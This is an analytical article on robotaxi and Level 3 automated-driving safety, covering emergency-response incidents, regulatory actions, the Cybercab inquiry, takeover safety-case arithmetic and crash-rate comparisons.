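Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, said only about 3% of such calls end with someone going to hospital. Austin officials also said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. These figures come from *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

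The cars apparently worked properly in these cases, but there was no taxi driver to shake the passenger awake. If a remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send a full response.

Patterson told the city council that this takes crews away from other emergencies. But a company can hardly ignore unresponsive passengers when about one in 33 of them needs a hospital. A better remedy might be a sensor that detects breathing, or a louder alarm and a vibrating seat. These would resolve many doubtful cases before anyone calls an ambulance. Sending a company employee would also help if the employee could arrive quickly enough.

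Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies lose much of their incentive to solve such problems when public services take responsibility for them. He says local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Charging companies for each call would restore some of the incentive, though it would also give them a reason to wait longer before asking for help.

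In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected unusual activity, and a remote assistant checked on her and called 911. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that this can be safer than relying on a taxi driver who may not know how to respond, which is a fair point as long as someone answers the call.

### When many cars stop at once

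One Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop at junctions with dead traffic lights and take turns with other vehicles, but many of them stopped and stayed there.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, explains that the cars were responding to uncertainty in their usual way. They would normally have asked remote staff for help, but the support service was overloaded with requests. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the substation lost several minutes freeing another car.

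Waymo was also hard to reach. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. Mayor Daniel Lurie could not get through at first either. He eventually wrote to Waymo's co-chief executive and demanded that she suspend the service, which the company did.

Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, which adds up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars. Workers had to clear about 60 cars by hand, so most stops evidently ended without anyone moving the car. GSMinfo's account does not give the time the last street was clear.

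A small remote team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose that 500 cars in a blacked-out city each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for confirmation. They would send 250 requests a minute. If an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents can handle 140 a minute, even if they ignore every other city, and the queue grows by 110 a minute. (These inputs are illustrative, apart from the 70 agents, which is Waymo's figure from two months after the blackout.)

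Hiring more agents would help, but a fleet would need far more than it uses on an ordinary day. The better remedy is for the car to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, or at least clear it, without contacting an agent. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Most may well be able to do so normally, but many waited in the road that day.

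In Wuhan, China, a malfunction in the robotaxis' own systems stopped at least 100 of them in the middle of the road, according to Engadget. The article doesn't give the recovery time or the underlying cause, so it is unclear whether a passenger's stop command would still have worked or whether remote staff could have moved the cars. The incident shows that one fault can disable many cars at once, even if each would have passed a safety test the day before.

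Floods are a third shared cause. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and later paused its Atlanta service when another did the same despite a software update. In November it paused its San Francisco service, but only after cars had blocked flooded junctions. Suspending a service before cars get stuck is a sensible use of human judgement, since dispatchers can check the forecast for areas the cars haven't reached yet.

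### Police and firefighters at the scene

Emergency crews deal with vehicles from several companies, each with its own way of stopping the car, opening the doors and contacting support. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants one standard procedure. He told Bloomberg that a firefighter with four minutes to reach an emergency will not look up which company built the car.

Austin police officers have found that knocking on the window of an empty Waymo makes the car call support. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Waymo told Jalopnik in 2024 that it had trained more than 15,000 first responders, but training is of limited use if an officer encounters a stuck car once a year and the procedure changes with the software.

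Emergency staff unlock the Cybercab's touchscreen control by showing identification to a camera on the pillar beside the door, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. If this check depends on a busy support line, it could fail in a blackout for the same reason as remote assistance.

Any standard would have to balance quick access against the risk of misuse. An external switch that anyone could find would help paramedics, but it would also help people like the men who stopped Amina V. A workable compromise might be a physical key that fits every company's cars, which fire services could carry as they do for lifts.

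### Incident counts without trip counts

None of these incident counts measures how risky a ride is. Calculating a rate from Austin's 99 calls would require the number of trips there over the same nine months. If Waymo had provided 10,000 trips a week, there would have been about one call per 3,900 trips, and at 30,000 a week, about one per 11,800. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures on sleeping passengers or emergencies during rides.

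City records have the same weakness. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month. But Waymo has grown to more than 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid trips a week, so incidents could rise even if each trip becomes less likely to cause one.

Press reports are even less representative because the press favours unusual cases. Pizzichillo's video drew more than five million views, and Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited behind two stationary Waymos for 50 minutes before calling the police. Such stories can show that a failure is possible and how the company responded, but not how common the failure is.

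Crash statistics can also understate problems. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, points out that they leave out incidents in which cars block ambulances or pass school buses without hitting anyone. A fleet could have a very good crash record and still delay people who need help. Measuring these delays would require the number of trips and a log of every unplanned stop, with its length, its cause and whether an emergency vehicle was waiting.

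### Regulators respond

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to companies that develop or run driverless vehicles. He described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or cones. Stumpf quotes him in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* as calling a car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public".

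Reports differ on the deadline. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) and *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (dpa-AFX, 2026) say the companies had to present solutions by the end of July, but Stumpf writes that NHTSA would arrange meetings by the end of the year. The letter names no company and, according to dpa-AFX, specifies no penalties, although Morrison threatened to use the agency's enforcement powers.

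Morrison also rightly rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A fleet that drives millions of miles a week will meet fires regularly, though a single car may seldom meet one. After one of its vehicles drove into an active emergency, Zoox recalled more than 100 that month because they failed to identify smoke.

Later in July, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants the standards to define what remote staff may authorise, require logs of what they do, and set out how quickly a regulator can withdraw their authority. Markey plans a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, delay, and reporting. The reporting would probably be the most useful part, because it is hard to judge the rest while the companies refuse to say how often remote staff help.

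States have acted more directly. Texas announced rules that require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets and strengthen oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human, calling the cars an immediate danger to public safety. Mondo attributes the ban to earlier incidents near San Francisco in which cars entered work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city it serves.

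### The Cybercab inquiry

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day the car began carrying paying passengers in Austin. The inquiry is more about the car's safety certification than its driving. Carmakers in the US certify their own vehicles, and Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard even though it has no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on the company's decision that some standards do not apply.

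The federal safety inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, but Texas had only 45 registered at the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Zoox took a different legal route and obtained an exemption that lets it charge for rides.

A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, including whether it had fitted a temporary steering wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Tesla could be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million, for failing to answer, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*. False answers could also lead to fines, but a fine would not in itself mean that the car breaks a standard.

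Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, notes that the public version contains no information. The only substantial document released is a 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA can still require a public version, and it has not said that the Cybercab fails any standard.

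Tesla may have legitimate trade secrets in its test data, but there seems to be little reason to treat every answer as one. Before they encounter the car, passengers and firefighters need to know how they can stop it.

In October, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, speed in school zones. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that the petition is based on one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and three video links. The agency has not yet decided whether this evidence justifies a full investigation.

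## The safety case that relies on human takeover

The maker of a Level 3 car does not have to show that its system can handle every situation. It can argue instead that a person will take over when the system reaches a limit. That argument has five premises:

1. The system recognises that it needs help.
2. It asks for help early enough.
3. A person is available to respond.
4. That person then drives correctly.
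5. If nobody takes over, the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

The last premise is a backup if either of the two about the person fails, but it doesn't help when the system fails to detect its own problem, because the system then neither requests a takeover nor stops.

### Does the system know, and does it ask in time?

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) separates hazards caused by failures from hazards caused by "performance insufficiencies". Systems are much better at detecting failures, such as a dead camera, which a car can test for. A radar that works as designed but mistakes a stopped car for a bridge has a performance insufficiency, and there is no fault to report. The Uber car in Tempe tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds without predicting her path, although nothing in it had broken.

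The evidence for self-recognition is therefore good for broken parts and known limits such as a motorway exit, but weak for things the system misperceives. Makers can improve self-recognition by fitting sensors that work on different principles, because a disagreement between a camera and a laser scanner is a warning, while two identical cameras may make the same mistake. A June 2026 amendment to the UN's global regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, has makers describe how a feature responds to failures, which may include redundancy and diversity of systems.

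Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to request a takeover early enough for the driver to respond before a planned event, but when an event is sudden, the car may have only a second or two. A credible safety case has to assign sudden hazards to the system and leave only slow ones to the driver, because a sudden hazard is too close for the driver to take over in time.

### Is anyone available, and do they drive well?

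The premise that a person is available to take over is easier to defend than most, because the car can check this continuously and begin stopping if nobody is. But the check can still pass someone who isn't ready to drive. One driver in the Volvo track experiment had both feet up on the seat, and would presumably have passed a check for blinking or open eyes.

In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed closing this gap in the new UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The ADS would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. If the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the ADS would have to cancel a handover it had started and stop the car.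 If the user had started the handover, the ADS could keep driving.

A handover that happens only once the car detects that the person is driving is better than one at a fixed moment, when the person may not be driving. It works only while the ADS can still drive, so it helps at a motorway exit but may not help after a serious fault.

The evidence on whether people drive correctly is the most mixed. All 33 drivers who received a takeover request on the Volvo track avoided the obstacle, while 50 of 113 drivers crashed in a deliberately hard simulator scenario. Much of the difference probably comes from how early the system issued the request, so a maker can't establish this premise without also showing that its system issues requests in time.

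### The backup stop, and what Level 2 lacks

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to stop if nobody responds to a takeover request. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules keep this idea for features with a fallback user and call the result a "mitigated risk condition". Regulators have not finished defining this condition. A British paper from September 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, has open questions about what it is, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer is responsible for afterwards. The risk can be substantial if the car has stopped in a live motorway lane.

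Level 2 lacks three of the five premises. The system is not generally required to detect its own errors, because that is the driver's job, so it can't guarantee a timely takeover request. It also has no backup that covers its own errors. Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to stop for an unresponsive driver, but the driver's inattention triggers that stop, and the system that carries it out may be the one that has just missed an obstacle.

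The safety case is left relying on a driver who must be attentive all the time and act correctly without a prompt. In the track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28% of supervising drivers hit an object they were looking at. A manufacturer could still argue that a car with a Level 2 feature is at least as safe as the same car without it, but that is a claim about crash rates, and insurers' data have so far shown little sign of a benefit.

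### How often would nobody handle it?

Suppose a Level 3 system needs help once every 10,000 km, always asks in time and cannot stop by itself. If people fail once in 1,000 requests, one event goes unhandled every 10 million km, and if they fail once in 20, one goes unhandled every 200,000 km. IIHS's comparison with Waymo implies that human drivers in the same cities have a police-reportable crash about once every 400,000 km. Some unhandled events would end harmlessly, but one every 200,000 km is still far too many.

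The other premises can be added with a short formula:

unhandled events per km = r × [(1 − d) + d × h × s]

Here r is the number of times the system needs help per kilometre, d is the share of those events it recognises in time, h is the share of takeover requests that people fail to handle, and s is the share of the car's own stops that fail. The table uses r = 1 in 10,000 km, and all the inputs are illustrative.

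| Recognised in time | People fail | Car's own stop fails | One unhandled event in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | No such stop | 10 million km |
| 100% | 1 in 20 | No such stop | 200,000 km |
| 100% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 20 million km |
| 98% | 1 in 1,000 | No such stop | 480,000 km |
| 98% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 490,000 km |

A car that can stop itself 99% of the time does better with unreliable people than a car that can't stop itself does with very reliable ones. But if the system misses 2% of events, the benefits of self-stopping and of reliable people almost disappear. The maker would then gain very little from better warnings or better-trained drivers, because in nearly all the unhandled events, the car would never have requested a takeover.

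The formula also multiplies h by s as if they were independent, which is optimistic because thick fog can hide an obstacle from the driver and the sensors at once.

### How many trials would prove it?

To show with 95% confidence that people fail no more than once in 1,000 takeover requests, a maker needs 2,995 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. If the trials were real requests, occurring once every 10,000 km, collecting 3,000 would take 30 million km of automated driving.

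Each trial should also use a different person who hasn't practised, since practice makes a second takeover noticeably faster. A single test would therefore need about two-thirds as many people as all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis combined, which had 4,556 participants.

In the European project L3Pilot, more than 750 users tested 70 vehicles in seven countries, according to its *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). If 750 people had each faced one takeover request and none had failed, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 250.

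A maker whose car has a reliable backup stop can accept a much higher rate of failed human takeovers. Showing that people fail to take over no more than once in 20 attempts requires only 59 trials without a failure. The maker then has to put most of its effort into proving that the car recognises its limits and stops safely, and it can test both without recruiting thousands of drivers.

### Controllability and the test with 20 drivers

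Carmakers have an established way to count drivers' actions towards a car's safety. Under ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in a car's electronics, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (whether the driver or others at risk could avoid harm). A hazard is "simply controllable" (C1) if at least 99% of people could avoid harm, "normally controllable" (C2) if at least 90% could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3) if fewer could.

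The ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, on a scale from A to D. For a life-threatening fault in an everyday driving situation, a C3 rating leads to level D, the strictest, while C2 leads to level C and C1 to level B. The requirements for the electronics are therefore less strict when the maker can rely more on drivers.

One accepted way to support a C2 rating is to expose 20 unprepared drivers to the fault and confirm that all of them cope. The method comes from an older code of practice for driver assistance, which L3Pilot traces to three European projects that ran from 1998 to 2008. With 95% confidence, 20 successes out of 20 show only that about 86% of drivers would cope (0.86²⁰ is just under 0.05), which is below the 90% that C2 requires. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers, and showing 99% would take 299.

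The test is more defensible than it sounds, because ISO 26262 also limits how often the faults should occur. At level C, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 10 million hours of driving, which is a billion km at 100 km/h. Even if 14% of drivers lost control after such a failure, that would be about one loss of control every 7 billion km.

Takeover requests are a normal part of using a Level 3 car, and in the example above one occurs every 10,000 km. If 14% of them went unhandled, that would be one failure about every 71,000 km. Controllability also traditionally assumes that the person is already driving and aware of the traffic, but a Level 3 user may be reading email. A 20-out-of-20 result is a reasonable screening test for a rare fault, but a maker shouldn't use it as evidence that people will answer routine requests.

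### What UL 4600 and the UN rules ask for

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. The maker must produce a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, and have it independently assessed. The standard has long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the maker must address or explain why they don't apply, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the maker can't assume that an attentive driver will handle any remaining risk.

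UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. A maker could track the share of takeover requests that people answer within ten seconds. If the safety case assumed 99.9% and the fleet recorded 97%, the maker would learn that the assumption was wrong long before the crash statistics changed.

The new UN rules make a safety case compulsory in countries that apply them. The system must match a competent and careful human driver and be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

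Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft global regulation had no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's chairs told the UN forum that the regulatory texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several provisions of Regulation 185 on how thoroughly makers must test. The maker must explain how it chose its test scenarios, include some in which the ADS has to start its fallback, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim to have covered the operational design domain. Foretellix sells software for measuring this kind of coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these provisions, but the quoted wording is clear enough.

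These targets concern situations, but the takeover argument also requires testing enough people. The draft guidance encourages makers to explain their number of participants, but the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) dropped sample-size statistics from the part on fallback tests. A maker could therefore simulate a fallback in 10,000 scenarios and test it on 20 people. An approval authority would have to calculate for itself how little a test on 20 people proves.

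Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. It wants NHTSA to secure an independent assessment. It also asks for incident reports that record whether the system requested a takeover, whether it began stopping the vehicle on its own, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet drove with the ADS on. This would improve on counting crashes. With a log of successful takeovers as well, regulators could estimate most of the quantities in the formula from real driving.

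The United States doesn't have to adopt any of this. Sidley thinks it "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces that the agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance, last published in 2017. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and remote assistance among the possible chapters and gives 31 July 2027 as the deadline for public comments.

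### Bainbridge's objection: better automation, worse backup

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed, mainly in industrial plants, that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice and has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when skill matters most. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

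In a Level 3 car, h would therefore rise as r falls. A driver who receives a takeover request every week will probably handle it better than one who receives the first in two years. Airlines give their pilots simulator training for this reason, but car owners get none.

Unlike the operators of an automated plant, drivers whose cars drive themselves only on motorways still practise steering and braking in town every day. But town driving gives them no practice in putting down a phone and making sense of three lanes of fast traffic in a few seconds.

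Bainbridge also stressed that people are bad at watching for rare events. This problem applies fully to Level 2, but Level 3 avoids much of it because the user doesn't have to watch.

The strongest reply is that unhandled events increase only if people get worse at taking over by a larger factor than the system reduces the need for help. Suppose better software cuts that need from once in 10,000 km to once in 100,000 km, while lack of practice raises the share of takeovers that fail from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Unhandled events then fall by half, from one in 10 million km to one in 20 million km. If the share of failures rose to 1 in 20 instead, there would be one unhandled event in 2 million km, five times as many as before the software improved.

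Nobody has measured how fast takeover skill fades over months of real use, so it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. Bainbridge's argument still shows that a maker can't test people once with an early version of its system and apply the result to a much better one. The maker would need to repeat the tests as takeover requests become rarer, ideally with owners who haven't had one for a long time.

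### Elish's objection: the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little real control over what happened. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

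The Tempe crash fits this pattern fairly well, since the operator pleaded guilty and prosecutors never charged Uber, despite its safety failings. But courts sometimes hold the manufacturer liable, as in the Key Largo verdict against Tesla. Some drivers, such as the drunk driver in Philadelphia, also deserve much of the blame.

Elish's argument is about blame, so it doesn't show that relying on a person is unsafe. It does show a common mistake in safety arguments, where a maker treats the driver's duty to take over as evidence that drivers will. Stating that duty in the owner's manual can affect who pays after a crash, but it isn't evidence for h. A maker that expects the driver to take the blame also has less reason to spend money on the backup stop.

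### The British answer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent blame from being misplaced this way. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it so they can step in immediately, which excludes Level 2. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and can be fined or lose the authorisation.

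The person in the driving seat of a car that may hand over control becomes the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request, and the transition period then runs out. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must deal safely with a person who never responds. The Act therefore makes most of the five premises conditions of authorisation.

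It doesn't remove the moral crumple zone entirely. Responsibility returns to the person when the period ends, even if they haven't yet understood the traffic, and someone who was asleep may need longer than the manufacturer allowed. A court would presumably consider whether the person was driving as well as could be expected, but the manufacturer would have a strong interest in showing that its warning came on time.

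The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations to take effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and to allow small passenger pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* summarises responses to a 39-question call for evidence on these principles. The final statement doesn't appear to be in force yet, so no user-in-charge has this protection.

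### A safety case without an occupant who takes over

A robotaxi company can leave premises about a person in the car out of its safety case. It then has to show that the system can detect when it reaches its limits and can always bring the car to a sufficiently safe stop. Level 2, by contrast, depends entirely on the person.

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* groups hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, how the ADS behaves in traffic, and how the service is run. For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and gathers evidence that its cars meet them, and it revisits the case as the software, service area and fleet change. The paper describes this method without including the evidence, so outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible but not whether the cars meet the criteria.

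Even though passengers don't drive, this kind of safety case has to cover what happens when they use a stop command at the wrong moment. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has a pull-over option and a Stop button between the overhead lights, according to Engadget.

### What the crash comparisons add

A driverless fleet's own record is direct evidence of how the cars perform without a driver. The best independent comparison is still the IIHS study, which found a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The study counted only 64 driverless crashes, so even if the human rate is exact, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%, which is still a large and fairly secure difference.

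Waymo's own figure, reported by Engadget, is higher, at 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, and a car that seldom speeds and has no drunk driver could well avoid serious crashes more often than minor ones. But serious crashes are rare, so the estimate is less certain, and Waymo both supplied the data and chose the benchmark. A third comparison, which the reinsurer Swiss Re published with Waymo in 2024, used insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles (40.7 million km), it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they depend less on what a company decides to report, though Waymo staff worked on this study too.

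These studies provide little evidence about deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matched the US fatality rate at the time. A company also changes its software many times over such a distance, so the early miles may be weak evidence of the latest version's safety.

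The comparisons also use the average human driver as a benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. The UN rules and the British Act set a higher standard, the competent and careful driver. A 68% reduction from the average probably exceeds that standard too, but nobody has shown by how much. Consumer Reports similarly considers the UN benchmark insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence.

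Automated vehicles can have a low crash rate overall and still handle some situations dangerously. Waymo's cars had a low crash rate when California took them off its freeways over their behaviour around work zones and a police roadblock. One company's safety record also does not apply to another company's cars. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, according to Engadget.

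Despite these limits, this evidence is much stronger than any available for Level 3. No maker has published a record of how often its Level 3 customers respond to takeover requests, and such a record may not appear soon, because two of the best-known systems are being phased out.

### What the driverless case owes to remote staff

The safety case for a driverless car still involves people. Waymo's crash record comes from cars that could request help from remote staff, so it reflects the cars and the staff together. It can't show how safe the cars would be if nobody answered their requests.

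If a car depends on a remote person for its fallback, it is Level 3 under J3016, and the maker has to prove all five premises for that person. If the car can always stop safely by itself, remote staff only help it continue, and a slow answer delays the trip. Waymo describes its service this way.

Two robotaxi incidents make this harder to accept in full. In one, a car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, so staff can affect safety even when they never steer. The safety case needs an estimate of how often remote assistants give wrong answers and how often the car catches the errors. In the other, during the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for help blocked streets and delayed an ambulance. A stationary car may be in a minimal risk condition for its own passengers while putting other people at risk.

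The drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version of the UN rules does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the UK proposed sorting remote support into four categories: switching a feature off remotely, managing a fleet, remote assistance and remote driving. It also suggested that regulators might develop requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

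That last requirement would be the most valuable. A company could test it by simulating several hundred cars in a city without traffic lights, cutting off all remote assistance, counting how many cars clear the junctions by themselves, and measuring how long the others block the road.
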